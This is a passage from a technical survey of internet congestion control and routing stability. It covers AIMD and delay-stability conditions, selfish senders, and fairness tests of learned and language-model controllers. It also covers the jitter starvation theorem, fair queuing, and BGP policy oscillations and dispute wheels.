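A congestion-control rule can aim to maximise the total value of delivered traffic instead of giving connections equal shares. In *On-Line End-to-End Congestion Control*, Garg and Young analyse a rule that raises and lowers sending rates multiplicatively, and prove that it brings this total close to the maximum. They point out that any rule that does this is necessarily unfair and may leave some connections with little or nothing.

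AIMD also never settles at a steady rate. In the example, the total keeps moving between about 50 and 100 units, because the senders discover the limit only by exceeding it. On a real link, the queue that built up before a cut can keep the link busy while the senders recover. Larger steps would equalise the shares sooner but overshoot further. The overshoot also grows with the number of senders. If each sender adds one unit at a time, two senders can exceed the limit by at most two units, but 50 can exceed it by up to 50.

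### How delay limits the reaction

In Chiu and Jain's model, all senders receive each signal at the same time and act on it before the next one arrives. Chiu and Jain did not resolve what happens when signals arrive late, and wrote that they could not guarantee convergence if the delays differed greatly between senders.

Mathematicians took up this question with models in which rates change continuously. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, proved that a broad family of AIMD-like rules is stable in networks of any size if there is no delay. They used a Lyapunov function, which does for continuous change what a potential function does for separate moves. Johari and Tan (2001), in *End-to-end congestion control for the Internet*, then derived a stability condition for networks with delay that requires each computer to know only its own round-trip time.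 They proved it for networks where all round-trip times are equal and conjectured that it also holds when they differ. Massoulié and Vinnicombe each proved the conjecture.

In 2002 Vinnicombe, in *On the Stability of Networks Operating TCP-like Congestion Control*, extended the result to a wider class of senders. The network returns to its equilibrium after a small disturbance if every sender satisfies

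k · B · T ≤ π/2.

Here T is the sender's round-trip time in seconds, and k measures how quickly the sender reacts. If the congestion signal is 10 per cent stronger than the level at which the sender would hold its current rate, the sender lowers that rate by 10k per cent per second. B limits how steeply the signal rises with traffic, so 1 per cent more traffic on a link strengthens its signal by at most B per cent.

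In this condition, k · B is the gain and T is the loop delay. The two servers at the start had nearly the same limit, since for long delays their gain times the delay also had to stay below about π/2. If B is 10 and the round trip takes 0.1 seconds, k can be at most about 1.57. Doubling the round trip to 0.2 seconds halves that limit. When routers average their traffic before they signal, Vinnicombe's guarantee requires k · B · T to be at most 1.

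The number of senders was decisive for the two servers, but it does not appear in this condition because each sender changes its rate in proportion to the rate itself. A thousand senders, each with a thousandth of the traffic, together react exactly as strongly as one sender with all of it. Nobody has to count the senders, but they must all use the same B.

Ordinary TCP lacks this property, because every sender adds one packet per round trip however small its share is. Doubling the number of senders therefore doubles how fast the total traffic grows. For ordinary TCP, Vinnicombe's condition with averaging routers requires each window to be larger than B packets. Suppose B is 20 and a path holds 400 packets. Ten senders with windows of 40 meet the condition, but 40 senders with windows of 10 do not. A network that fails the condition may not oscillate, but Kelly shows that the limit of π/2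 can be exact when all the senders share one congested link and have the same round-trip time. At that limit, the traffic rises and falls once every four round trips.

Vinnicombe suggested adding a fixed fraction of a packet, 1/B, for every acknowledgement, which makes growth proportional to the sender's rate. Kelly warned that old and new versions of TCP might not share links fairly during a changeover. One proposal he discusses would use the new rule only for very large windows, where ordinary TCP adapts too slowly.

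These results come from simplified models that treat traffic as a continuous fluid and assume that packets spend much less time in queues than travelling. Vinnicombe said this second assumption was not true of the internet of 2002. The results also depend on how the signal responds to load. Kelly originally argued that full queues help keep TCP stable, but withdrew the argument in a corrected version of his paper after the engineer Srikant found an error. If routers signal congestion only when their queues overflow, larger windows make the stability condition harder to meet.

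The condition also covers only small disturbances. *Global Stability of Internet Congestion Controllers with Heterogeneous Delays* (Ying, Dullerud and Srikant) gives a sufficient condition for stability from any starting point. Other control rules can avoid the limit. *Delay-Independent Stability and Performance of Distributed Congestion Control* (Zhang, Kang and Loguinov, 2007) identifies a class of rules that remain stable on a single link whatever the delay.

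### Unequal conditions and selfish senders

AIMD gives equal shares only if the senders follow compatible rules and receive the same signals. Even identical copies of TCP do not share equally when their round trips differ, because a sender with a short round trip enlarges its window more often and sends each window's worth of packets in less time. According to Kelly's formula, a sender that loses 1 per cent of its packets transmits about 14 packets per round trip. That is 1,400 packets a second if the round trip takes 0.01 seconds, and 140 if it takes 0.1 seconds.

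Small differences in software also affect how bandwidth is divided. In Jacobson's test of the new version, two connections got 8 kilobytes per second each and the other two got 4.5. The slower pair were sending to computers with older software, which acknowledged packets in batches. This made the slower pair transmit in bursts and lose packets more than three times as often as the faster pair.

The equal-shares argument also assumes that all senders learn of an overload together. The textbook chapter *Dynamics of TCP* likewise assumes that two connections either both lose a packet in a given round trip or neither does, and calls this assumption "suspect". When a full queue drops only one sender's packet, only that sender cuts its rate. Learned controllers may depart further from these assumptions, since training can produce a rule that is incompatible with AIMD.

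A sender may also have a reason to break the rule, because it gains capacity if it does not halve its rate after a loss and everyone else does. In 2002 Akella, Seshan and colleagues used analysis and simulation to find the equilibria of a game in which every sender chooses its own increase and decrease amounts to maximise its own throughput (*Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*).

The equilibria among selfish senders were reasonably efficient when they used Reno, an older version of TCP, and routers simply discarded packets when the queue was full. Reno recovers poorly when it loses several packets at once and often has to wait for a timer, so an aggressive sender reduces its own performance. A later version, SACK, lets the receiver report exactly which packets have arrived. This helped each sender recover from losses, but it also removed the penalty for aggression, and the equilibria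 became very inefficient.

Akella and colleagues found that a simple change to the routers, based on a method called CHOKe, restored efficiency. In CHOKe, a congested router compares each arriving packet with one drawn at random from its queue and discards both if they belong to the same connection. A connection that fills much of the queue therefore loses packets most often, and the router needs no record of who sent what. This is an *admission rule*, a check applied where actions reach the shared system, whichever agent proposed them. Jacobson had argued in 1988 that senders could prevent overload but not ensure fair shares, because only the routers where connections meet have the necessary information.

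A check on each connection does not limit how many connections a user opens. Zhang, Towsley and Gong (2005), in *TCP Connection Game*, studied users who run standard TCP but choose how many connections to open. If two users have the same round-trip time and one opens nine connections while the other opens one, the first gets 90 per cent of the link. Opening another connection always benefits the user, whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to open as many as possible. The link stays full, but the routers discard more and more packets. When they discard half, the senders transmit two packets for every one that arrives, and without a cap on connections the waste has no upper limit. The waste is bounded if sending packets has some disadvantage for the users, or if they take the harm to the network into account.

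## Learned congestion controllers sharing one link

For more than a decade, researchers have been building senders that learn how fast to send instead of following a fixed rule such as AIMD. They hope to use mobile and satellite links better and keep queues short. Their experiments are the closest existing test of what happens when learned agents replace a rule that has a proven guarantee. Most used emulated links, in which a computer imitates the speed, delay and queue of a real network.

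### Observation, action and reward

A controller based on reinforcement learning works in short intervals. At the end of each interval, the sender summarises its recent throughput, round-trip times and losses in an *observation*. A neural network turns this into an *action*, usually a new window size. During training, a formula calculates a *reward* from the result, and the training program adjusts the network until its actions earn high rewards over time.

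The reward formula has a large effect on how a sender treats its competitors. Aurora, one of the first of these controllers, used

reward = 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss.

Aurora's reward formula does not account for how much bandwidth other senders get. In *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024) ran several Aurora senders on one link. Aurora was so aggressive that it left its competitors no bandwidth.

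Later designers tried to make their controllers fairer. Orca combines a neural network with Cubic, a widely used descendant of AIMD whose window grows along a cubic curve between losses. The network resets the window at intervals, and Cubic adjusts it after every acknowledgement in between. Orca's designers expected it to inherit Cubic's fairness.

Sage learned from recordings of existing algorithms, including Cubic, instead of from its own trials. In some of the recordings, these algorithms compete with Cubic, and Sage's reward is higher for those that share fairly with Cubic.

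Liao and colleagues built Astraea by training together several senders that all use the same neural network. During training, a central program collects the senders' observations and gives a reward that depends partly on how evenly and steadily they share the link. In use, each sender uses only its own measurements.

### Vivace's theorem and its premises

Vivace has no neural network and no training phase. It learns while it sends, by trying slightly different rates and moving towards the better one. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *PCC Vivace*, score each rate with a utility function,

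u = x^0.9 − 900 · x · g − 11.35 · x · L,

where x is the sending rate in megabits per second (Mbps), g is how fast the round-trip time is growing, in seconds per second, and L is the fraction of packets lost. The sender tries rates 5 per cent above and below its current one and estimates the slope of the utility from the two scores. It then changes its rate in proportion to that slope.

When Vivace is sending at 50 Mbps on an uncrowded link, it tries 52.5 and 47.5 Mbps, which score about 35.3 and 32.3. The score rises by about 0.6 per Mbps, so Vivace first raises its rate by 0.6 Mbps. If 50 Mbps already fills the link, sending at 52.5 Mbps adds 0.05 seconds of queueing delay every second, and the score for that rate drops to about −2,330. The formula then gives a cut far larger than the sender's whole rate, so a separate limit caps the first change at 5 per cent.

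Dong and colleagues proved that any number of Vivace senders with the same utility function will converge to equal rates on a shared link. The function gives each sender a score, and an extra Mbps adds about 0.71 to the score of a sender at 10 Mbps but only 0.58 at 80 Mbps. Once the link is full, adding traffic also lowers the larger sender's score more, because the penalty for a growing queue applies to everything it sends. The smaller sender therefore gains more by speeding up, and the rates move towards each other.

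The theorem assumes a single congested link with one first-come, first-served queue, and senders that can measure how their rates affect their scores. It also assumes that the steps start very large and shrink towards zero. Dong and colleagues found this impractical, because a sender could jump between 1 and 500 Mbps within tens of milliseconds and later adapt too slowly to new conditions. The proof therefore does not fully cover the working program, which starts with small steps and enlarges them while successive changes go in the same direction.

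Liao and colleagues found that the size of these steps is hard to choose. With a round-trip time of 120 milliseconds, three Vivace senders hardly reached a fair split before the test ended. Larger initial steps fixed this, but with those larger steps and a round-trip time of 12 milliseconds, the senders hardly converged.

Senders with different utility functions can also reach an equilibrium. Dong and colleagues proved that, for a related function with an adjustable penalty c for losses, each sender gets 1/c of the link if these fractions add up to one. On a 100 Mbps link, two senders with penalties of 4/3 and 4 get 75 and 25 Mbps. However, someone has to choose all the penalties together, which is difficult when different companies own the senders.

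### Putting the controllers in pairs

*Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, University of Sussex, 2025) compares Vivace, Orca, Sage and Astraea with Cubic and version 3 of Google's BBR. The researchers analysed 6,270 flows, or data transfers, over 404 hours of emulation. For the three controllers with neural networks, they used the trained models released by the original developers.

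In the main fairness test, two flows with the same controller shared a 100 Mbps link. The second flow started a quarter of the way through the first. Near the end, after both had had time to settle, the researchers measured each flow's goodput, the rate at which it delivered useful data. They divided the slower flow's goodput by the faster one's to get the *goodput ratio*, which is 1 for equal shares. They also varied the size of the link's buffer, which holds queued packets, and measured it in *bandwidth-delay products*. One bandwidth-delay product is the amount of data needed to fill the path without a queue, which is one megabyte at 100 Mbps with a round-trip time of 80 milliseconds.

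With a buffer of one bandwidth-delay product, one Orca flow consistently got more than twice as much bandwidth as the other (a ratio below 0.5). Cubic on its own was much fairer. Orca's congestion window also oscillated around the unequal split instead of correcting it. Building Cubic into a learned controller therefore did not preserve Cubic's fairness. Liao and colleagues suggest that the learned part may suppress the packet losses that AIMD needs to equalise shares.

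Astraea was highly fair when the base round-trip time, measured without queueing, was within the 10 to 140 milliseconds covered in its training. It was less fair when two flows both had base round-trip times of 160 to 200 milliseconds. With four flows at 200 milliseconds, the rates quickly settled but were very unequal, because the first flow was aggressive towards all the later ones. A test that measured only whether the rates settled would not have detected this unfairness.

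Sage shared the link fairly in most conditions but was sometimes slow to do so. In one run with an 80-millisecond round trip, it reached a fair split only after 110 seconds. When the buffer was smaller than any in its training, Sage shared less fairly and its results varied widely between runs. Mazilu and colleagues report that Sage's sending rate oscillated in conditions outside its training range, and that this slowed convergence.

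Vivace was about as fair as its theorem predicts when both flows had the same round-trip time, but no fairer than Cubic. When the round-trip times differed, the flow with the shorter one dominated. Vivace measures and adjusts once per round trip, so that flow changed its rate more often. Astraea, which adjusts at fixed intervals whatever the round-trip time, did best in this test, even when one of the flows was outside its training range.

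These results are less favourable to Astraea than those of its designers, who reported an average Jain index of 0.991. Jain's index measures how evenly senders share a link. It is 1 for equal shares and 0.9 when one of two senders gets twice as much as the other. Mazilu and colleagues found that the configuration files published with Astraea turned on fair queuing in the emulated links. With fair queuing, the link itself divides capacity between flows, so it can make almost any controller look fair. Mazilu and colleagues believe this explains the difference, but could not be certain. They found that Astraea converged quickly and stably on ordinary queues, but not always to fair shares.

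Mazilu and colleagues also describe Jury, a newer controller designed to be fair over a wider range of conditions. Its neural network takes only relative changes in delay and loss as input, and outputs a range of possible adjustments instead of a single one. A fixed formula then selects a value from this range, using an estimate of how much of the link the flow already occupies. Jury's designers report that it works far beyond its training conditions, but Mazilu and colleagues could not test it because its code was not public.

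### Mixing different controllers

A new controller has to share links with older ones. Mazilu and colleagues tested each controller against one Cubic flow and varied which started first. The table shows the results on a 100 Mbps link with a base round-trip time of 100 milliseconds. Buffer sizes are in bandwidth-delay products.

| Competing with Cubic | Buffer of 0.2 | Buffer of 1 | Buffer of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
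| Orca | Orca dominates | Fair if Cubic starts first; Orca dominates if Orca does | Orca gets nothing if Cubic starts first; shares swing if Orca does |
| Sage | Slowly gives up most of its bandwidth | Gives up its bandwidth | Gives up its bandwidth |
| Astraea | Fairer, with Cubic not losing out | Cubic dominates | Cubic dominates |
| Vivace | Cubic dominates | Cubic dominates | Cubic dominates |
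| BBR version 3 | BBR dominates | BBR dominates | Fair in the end |

Cubic increases its sending rate until the buffer overflows. Astraea slows down when delay rises, because its reward penalises delay, so it loses more bandwidth to Cubic when a larger buffer lets Cubic build a longer queue. Orca relies on the shortest round-trip time and highest bandwidth it has observed. If Cubic has already filled the queue when Orca starts, Orca can't measure the empty path and takes too little bandwidth. Orca loses much less if it starts first, because its measurements are then accurate. The outcome therefore depends on the order in which the controllers start as well as on which controllers share the link. BBR's results show that controllers designed entirely by people can also share a link badly.

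The number of competing flows changed the results again. With a small buffer and a 30-millisecond round trip, a single Astraea flow got at least ten times as much bandwidth as the average Cubic flow. Sage became more aggressive towards Cubic as more Cubic flows joined. Mazilu and colleagues suspect this is because Sage was trained with no more than two Cubic flows at a time. Pairwise tests can therefore be a poor guide to how a controller will behave with many competing flows.

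In *CCA Reimagined*, Qin, Wang and Shangguan (2026) let GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, choose the congestion window in simulated networks. In their first design, the sender consulted the model when delay rose towards the level at which an ordinary sender had first lost a packet. It waited at least two seconds between calls, or more than 20 round trips of about 90 milliseconds each, so that the effect of one change could appear before the next. Ordinary TCP rules controlled the window between calls.

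Qin and colleagues report that their language-model controllers cut latency by up to half compared with traditional rules, with almost no loss of throughput. The language-model senders shared the link fairly among themselves but lost bandwidth to conventional senders, because those enlarged their windows more aggressively. In the first design, the model rarely increased its window.

### Mistaking distance for congestion

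Mazilu and colleagues also ran each controller alone on a link whose speed and base round-trip time changed at random every ten seconds. Cubic made the best use of the link, with BBR close behind. Astraea achieved less than half of the best possible throughput, and Sage did worst. Astraea treats the shortest round-trip time it has measured as the delay of an empty path. When the path became longer, it counted the extra travel time as queueing delay and slowed down, although the link had spare capacity.

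The older controllers had the opposite weakness. When the researchers varied the link's speed and its rate of random packet loss but kept the base round-trip time fixed, Cubic and BBR slowed down badly, while random losses had little effect on Orca, Sage and Astraea. Each kind of controller failed when something other than congestion triggered its main congestion signal.

Real networks also produce small, irregular delays, or *jitter*, unrelated to congestion. Wi-Fi equipment may hold acknowledgements and send them in batches, and a busy computer may take a few milliseconds to process a packet. Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan proved in *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control* (2022) that jitter can cause extreme unfairness among senders that all run the same program.

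In Vegas, a congestion controller from 1994, an error of 0.45 milliseconds in measuring queueing delay can change a sender's rate tenfold. Each sender tries to keep a fixed number of its own packets in the queue, for example four. Four packets of 1,500 bytes take 0.5 milliseconds to cross a 96 Mbps link and 0.05 milliseconds to cross a 960 Mbps link. A sender that measures a queueing delay of 0.5 milliseconds therefore settles at 96 Mbps, and one that measures 0.05 milliseconds settles at 960 Mbps.

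Suppose two of these senders share a 1,056 Mbps link, and each already knows the delay of its empty path. The real queueing delay is 0.05 milliseconds, but equipment on one sender's path adds another 0.45 milliseconds. That sender measures 0.5 milliseconds and transmits at 96 Mbps, while the other transmits at 960 Mbps. Together they fill the link, so the queue does not change and neither sender adjusts its rate, although an equal split would give each 528 Mbps.

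### The starvation theorem

The theorem applies to any controller that meets three conditions. It must respond the same way to the same measurements. It must use at least some fixed fraction f of a link's capacity, however fast the link is. And when it runs alone on a steady path, its delay must settle into a range whose width never exceeds some value δ. If jitter can exceed 2δ, then for any ratio s, some pattern of jitter gives one of two senders at least s times the throughput of the other.

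The proof starts with the controller running alone on each of an infinite series of links. Each link is s/f times as fast as the one before, where s is the intended ratio between the shares and f is the minimum fraction of a link that the controller uses. For a ratio of ten and a controller that uses at least half of every link, each link is 20 times as fast as the last. The settled delays all fall within a limited range, so at least two of the links must produce almost the same delay. If their capacities are C₁ and C₂, with C₂ at least s/f times C₁, the controller sends at most C₁ on the slower link and at least f · C₂ on the faster one, which is at least s · C₁.

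Two copies of the controller then share a link with capacity C₁ + C₂. One starts in the state it had reached on the slower link, and the other in the state it had reached on the faster one. Jitter adds just enough delay to each path to reproduce the measurements its copy received when running alone. Because the controller always responds the same way to the same measurements, both copies continue at their old rates, and the unequal split can last forever.

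Arun and colleagues tested whether this could happen with real programs. Vivace's delay varies by at most a twentieth of the base round-trip time, so on a 60-millisecond path the theorem requires more than 6 milliseconds of jitter. Their emulator was noisy, so they used a larger disturbance, delivering one sender's acknowledgements only at multiples of 60 milliseconds. On a 120 Mbps link, that sender got 9.9 Mbps and the other got 99.4. Both senders had the same utility function, but their measurements were no longer comparable. BBR shared bandwidth unevenly even without added jitter. A flow with a base round-trip time of 40 milliseconds got 8.3 Mbps, while one with 80 milliseconds got 107. Vivace and BBR both make some random choices, which the theorem does not allow for, but this made little difference in practice.

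The theorem applies to any controller that meets its conditions, including a trained neural network. Orca, Sage and Astraea work over a limited range of speeds, so they may not meet the condition about very fast links. In that case the shares might not become arbitrarily unequal, but the controllers would still have trouble telling jitter from congestion. Arun and colleagues could not rule out that machine learning might one day separate the two reliably, but they consider the problem inherently difficult because delay patterns on real paths vary so much.

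The theorem does not cover AIMD because AIMD's queue never settles. An AIMD sender's rate depends on how often it loses packets, which small errors in delay do not directly affect. When Arun and colleagues made one receiver acknowledge packets in groups of up to four, the faster flow got 2.7 times the throughput of the slower one with Reno and 3.2 times with Cubic. They argue that such unfairness has a limit. But in *FRCC*, Agarwal, Arun and Seshan (2026) later held one flow's acknowledgements for 32 milliseconds at a time and found that the unfairness of both Reno and Cubic increased with the speed of the link.

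### A controller with a proven limit on unfairness

FRCC is the first controller with a proven limit on how unfair it can become under jitter. A sender's fair rate is the link's capacity divided by the number of senders. Most controllers infer this rate directly from delay or loss, so they must represent a wide range of rates with a small range of signals. FRCC uses delay only to signal the number of senders and measures the capacity separately.

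The senders aim for 10 milliseconds of queueing delay per sender, so if the delay is 30 milliseconds, each estimates that three senders share the link. An error of 5 milliseconds changes this estimate by half a sender, whatever the speed of the link.

To measure capacity, a sender briefly sends extra data and measures how much the delay rises. If 3.6 megabits of extra data add 40 milliseconds, the link carries 90 Mbps. A sender at 60 Mbps calculates that 1.5 senders at that rate would fill the link. That is fewer than three, so it slows down. A sender at 10 Mbps calculates that nine would fill it, so it speeds up. The two estimates agree only when every sender has 30 Mbps.

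The starvation theorem doesn't apply to FRCC because FRCC doesn't keep delays within a narrow range. Its probes deliberately change the delay by more than the expected jitter, so a sender can distinguish their effect from noise. The size of each probe depends on the sender's rate and the estimated number of senders, so the sender doesn't need to know the link's capacity in advance.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that without jitter any number of FRCC senders converge to equal shares, under simplifying assumptions such as probes that never overlap. With jitter, they proved that if two senders have the same base round-trip time, neither ends up with more than 6.6 times the other's throughput. This bound is for idealised traffic, and momentary jitter could push the actual ratio to about 13. They proved the jitter result using a program that checks logical formulas automatically, which was too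 slow for more than two senders. In tests with three flows, the shares were nearly equal even when one path had 128 milliseconds of jitter.

The proofs hold only if every sender runs FRCC and the buffer is large enough to avoid losses. FRCC also takes tens of seconds to converge and was not designed to coexist with other controllers. It is a fixed rule developed together with its proof, and nobody has yet trained a controller with a comparable guarantee.

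### Certifying one controller

Researchers can prove some properties of a single learned controller. One way is to calculate limits on a neural network's output for a range of possible observations. This can show, for example, that a sender never enlarges its window while delay remains high. Canopy, a method for training congestion controllers, uses such checks during training, and the controller gets a higher reward for satisfying the required properties even in the worst case.

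Vivace instead guarantees, in theory, that a single sender's average regret tends to zero in any network conditions. Regret measures how much worse the sender did than the best fixed rate would have done under the conditions it actually experienced. The guarantee does not account for how other senders might have reacted to a different rate and changed those conditions.

Allegro, Vivace's predecessor, can perform well alone but divide a link unfairly when two senders share it. Arun and colleagues found that one Allegro sender used the full capacity of a 120 Mbps link despite random loss of 2 per cent of its packets. Two senders shared the link fairly and efficiently when both had this loss, but when only one did, it got 10.3 Mbps and the other got 99.1 Mbps. A certificate for one Allegro sender with 2 per cent loss would have been correct but would not have predicted this unfairness. When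 senders share a link, each one's actions change what the others observe, so a proof has to cover all of them together.

Proofs of this kind are difficult even for simple rules. Arun and colleagues used an automated verifier to show that two AIMD senders with a buffer of one bandwidth-delay product avoid unlimited starvation, but only over periods of ten round trips. For mixtures of controllers, researchers mostly search for failures, which can reveal a bad combination but cannot prove that none exists. *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions* (Ware, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents HarmGen, a tool that uses a genetic algorithm to look for conditions in which different controllers harm each other. In 300 experiments, it found cases about as harmful as those from a systematic sweep of 3,500.

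### Fair queuing

A link can also protect senders from one another regardless of how they work. Under *fair queuing*, the link keeps a separate queue for each flow and serves the queues in turn. If three flows share a 90 Mbps link and always have packets waiting, each gets 30 Mbps. If one needs only 10 Mbps, the other two get 40 Mbps each. A flow that sends too fast lengthens its own queue and loses its own packets. Like CHOKe, fair queuing is an admission rule, but it divides capacity directly instead of penalising heavy users.

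The starvation theorem covers senders that share a single queue and does not apply to links with fair queuing. In *Congestion control algorithms are not fair* (2022), an article for APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, Arun advises operators to provide support inside the network, including fair queuing, if they cannot trust the senders' algorithms. Routers can also mark packets when their queues grow. Jitter can't produce such a mark, and Arun and colleagues conjecture that controllers which respond to marks and ignore small losses could avoid starvation.

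Fair queuing limits the harm a sender can do to others, but a poor controller can still perform badly. For example, a sender that mistakes a longer path for congestion will use too little of its share. As with standard TCP, users can also get a larger share by opening extra connections, unless the link counts each user's connections together. Equal shares may also not be what the parties want. *Principles for Internet Congestion Management*, a presentation to internet researchers, notes that fair queuing makes shares independent of the senders' algorithms but can produce allocations that don't match the internet's economic arrangements.

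Some links carry too much traffic for fair queuing to be practical. According to Arun, operators then limit traffic before it reaches the busiest routers, at points where fair queuing may still be possible. Another option is to have a central system allocate bandwidth, as Microsoft does with SWAN and Google with BwE.

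## Internet routing policies that never settle

A company can allocate bandwidth centrally inside its own network, but nobody has that authority over the routes between companies. The internet consists of more than 75,000 separately run networks, or *autonomous systems*, which belong to internet providers, businesses and universities. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to find routes to one another. A network that can reach a destination announces its route to neighbouring networks, listing the networks along the way. Each neighbour ignores any route that already lists it, so that traffic does not travel in circles, and chooses one of the rest to use. It ranks routes by its owner's private policy and compares their lengths only to break ties. It then adds itself to the chosen route's list and announces only that route to neighbours of its choice.

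BGP routers follow fixed rules and people write their policies, so BGP is evidence about simple automation, not learned agents. The ARPANET's routers all chose routes to minimise delay, whereas BGP routers apply the policies of owners who want different things.

### Three networks with no stable choice

In an arrangement researchers call the "Bad Gadget", networks 1, 2 and 3 each have a direct link to a destination d and links to one another. Network 1 prefers reaching d through 3 to using its direct link, 2 prefers going through 1, and 3 prefers going through 2. None of them accepts a longer route. *Neighbor-Specific BGP* (Wang, Schapira and Rexford, 2009) uses this example to show how BGP can oscillate forever. The table shows one full cycle.

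| Step | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | through 3 | direct | direct | 3 switches to its favourite route, through 2 |
| 1 | through 3 | direct | through 2 | 1 loses its route, because 3 no longer goes direct |
| 2 | direct | direct | through 2 | 2 switches to its favourite route, through 1 |
| 3 | direct | through 1 | through 2 | 3 loses its route, because 2 no longer goes direct |
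| 4 | direct | through 1 | direct | 1 switches to its favourite route, through 3 |
| 5 | through 3 | through 1 | direct | 2 loses its route, because 1 no longer goes direct |
| 6 | through 3 | direct | direct | Same state as step 0 |

The routes never settle, even though only one network changes its route at a time and each has accurate, current information about the others' choices. Those two conditions would have stabilized the cars and the servers.

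The three networks have no stable state. In a stable state, each network would take its preferred route whenever it could, so 1 would go through 3 exactly when 3 goes direct, 2 would go through 1 exactly when 1 goes direct, and 3 would go through 2 exactly when 2 goes direct. Suppose 1 goes direct. Then 2 goes through 1, so 3 has to go direct, and 1 would switch to the route through 3. Suppose instead that 1 goes through 3. Then 3 goes direct, which means that 2 does not, so 2 must go through 1. But 2 can do that only if 1 goes direct, which contradicts the assumption.

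In a stable state, direct and indirect routes would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of networks. A ring of four would have two stable states.

Damping cannot stop this oscillation, because these policies have no equilibrium, however slowly the networks react. Changing which routes the networks offer one another can help. At step 1, network 3 stops offering network 1 its direct route because it has started sending its own traffic through 2, even though the direct link still works. Wang and colleagues propose that each network choose a route separately for each neighbour, from those it is willing to offer that neighbour. Network 3 could then send its own traffic through 2 and still carry network 1's traffic over the direct link. If all three networks did this, each would get its favourite route and the changes would stop. Routers would have to forward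 traffic differently depending on where it came from, which Wang and colleagues say existing equipment can do.

### Stable paths and dispute wheels

To find out which policies are safe, Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, reduced BGP to a mathematical problem. An instance of the *stable paths problem* is a set of linked networks, one of which is the destination. Every other network u has a list of permitted paths to the destination and a ranking of them. A solution gives each network u a path π(u) such that

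π(u) = the highest-ranked permitted path that consists of u followed by π(v), for some neighbour v.

If no neighbour offers a permitted path, π(u) is empty. A solution is an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best outcome for the networks as a group.

The Bad Gadget has no solution, while other sets of policies have one or several. For example, if two networks each prefer the route through the other, there are two solutions. In each, one network goes direct and the other routes through it. The networks may still fail to reach either solution. If both start with direct routes and switch at the same moment, neither has a direct route for the other to use, so both switch back. They can repeat this forever if their timing stays matched. Griffin and colleagues also describe a "Naughty Gadget" that has exactly one solution but can oscillate for any length of time before reaching it.

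Deciding whether a solution exists is *NP-complete*. Anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but computer scientists know of no method that finds one quickly in every case, and they expect that no such method exists. Griffin and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete by turning logic puzzles into networks. Each true-or-false variable becomes a pair of networks with two stable states, and each condition on the variables becomes a Bad Gadget that can settle only if the condition holds. The whole network therefore has a stable state only if the puzzle has an answer. Even a supervisor who knew every network's policy might be unable to tell whether the policies are compatible, and networks seldom publish their policies in full.

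Griffin and colleagues instead looked for a pattern whose absence guarantees stability. A *dispute wheel* is a ring of networks u₁, u₂, …, uₖ. Each uᵢ has a spoke, which is a path Qᵢ to the destination, and a path Rᵢ along the rim to the next network in the ring. Each network ranks the route along the rim and down the next spoke, Rᵢ followed by Qᵢ₊₁, at least as high as its own spoke Qᵢ. In the Bad Gadget, the spokes are the three direct links.

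A set of policies with no dispute wheel has exactly one solution, and BGP will reach it regardless of message timing, as long as routers eventually process every message. This remains true if links fail, because removing links cannot create a dispute wheel.

To prove that a solution exists, Griffin and colleagues build the routes outwards from the destination. At each step, they look for a network whose best remaining route goes directly to a network with a settled route, and they settle that route too. If no such network exists, every unsettled network next to the settled part must prefer a route through other unsettled networks. They follow that preferred route to the last unsettled network on it, which has the same kind of preference, and continue from there. Since the number of networks is finite, they eventually return to one they have already visited, and the networks in that loop form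 a dispute wheel.

The theorem explains why routing by distance is safe. Suppose all networks rank routes by adding up the same positive link costs. In a dispute wheel, every network would then satisfy

cost(Rᵢ) + cost(Qᵢ₊₁) ≤ cost(Qᵢ).

Adding these inequalities around the ring cancels the spokes and leaves a total rim cost of zero or less, which is impossible with positive costs. A dispute wheel can therefore arise only if networks rank routes by something other than a shared measure of distance. This argument also assumes that costs stay fixed when traffic moves, whereas the ARPANET's delays changed.

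The absence of a dispute wheel guarantees convergence, but some systems with one also converge. Suppose network 3 in the Bad Gadget gains a link to a network e and prefers the route through e to all others. Network 3 then always uses e. Network 1 does not accept the longer route through 3 and e, so it goes direct, and network 2 goes through 1. The old preferences still form a dispute wheel, but the routes stay stable unless the link to e fails, which starts the endless cycle. Griffin and colleagues built a similar four-network example, in which a stable system loses its only solution when one link fails.

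Routing policies are guaranteed to converge only if they have exactly one stable solution. Sami, Schapira and Zohar proved in 2009 that any set of policies with two stable solutions can oscillate under some timing of the messages, a result that Nazer and Selvakumar restate in *BGP Converges to stable solution in Interdomain routing* (2010). But having one solution is not enough to guarantee convergence, since the Naughty Gadget has exactly one and can still oscillate. Researchers have no simple test that separates all the safe policies from the unsafe ones.

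### Business rules that prevent disputes

Nobody checks the internet's policies for dispute wheels, yet most routes are stable. Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, offered an explanation based on how networks pay one another. A *customer* pays a *provider* to connect it to the rest of the internet. Two *peers* carry traffic between their respective customers free of charge. Gao and Rexford proved that BGP always converges if three conditions hold:

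- A network prefers any route through a customer to any route through a peer or provider.
- A network announces all its routes to its customers, but announces to peers and providers only its own addresses and the routes it learned from customers.
- No network is indirectly its own provider. If A buys from B and B buys from C, then C does not buy from A.

The Bad Gadget cannot satisfy all three. Suppose d is a customer of network 1. Network 1 prefers the route through 3 to this customer route, so 3 must also be a customer of 1. Network 3 may announce only customer routes to its provider, network 1, so d must be a customer of 3. The same reasoning makes 2 a customer of 3, and then 1 a customer of 2. Each network is therefore indirectly its own provider, which breaks the third condition. Starting with d as a customer of 2 or 3 leads to the same result.

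If d is not a customer of any of the networks, each network learns its direct route from a peer or provider and may announce that route only to its own customers. Network 1 would then have to be a customer of 3, 3 a customer of 2, and 2 a customer of 1, which is again a forbidden cycle. The three conditions also rule out larger dispute wheels.

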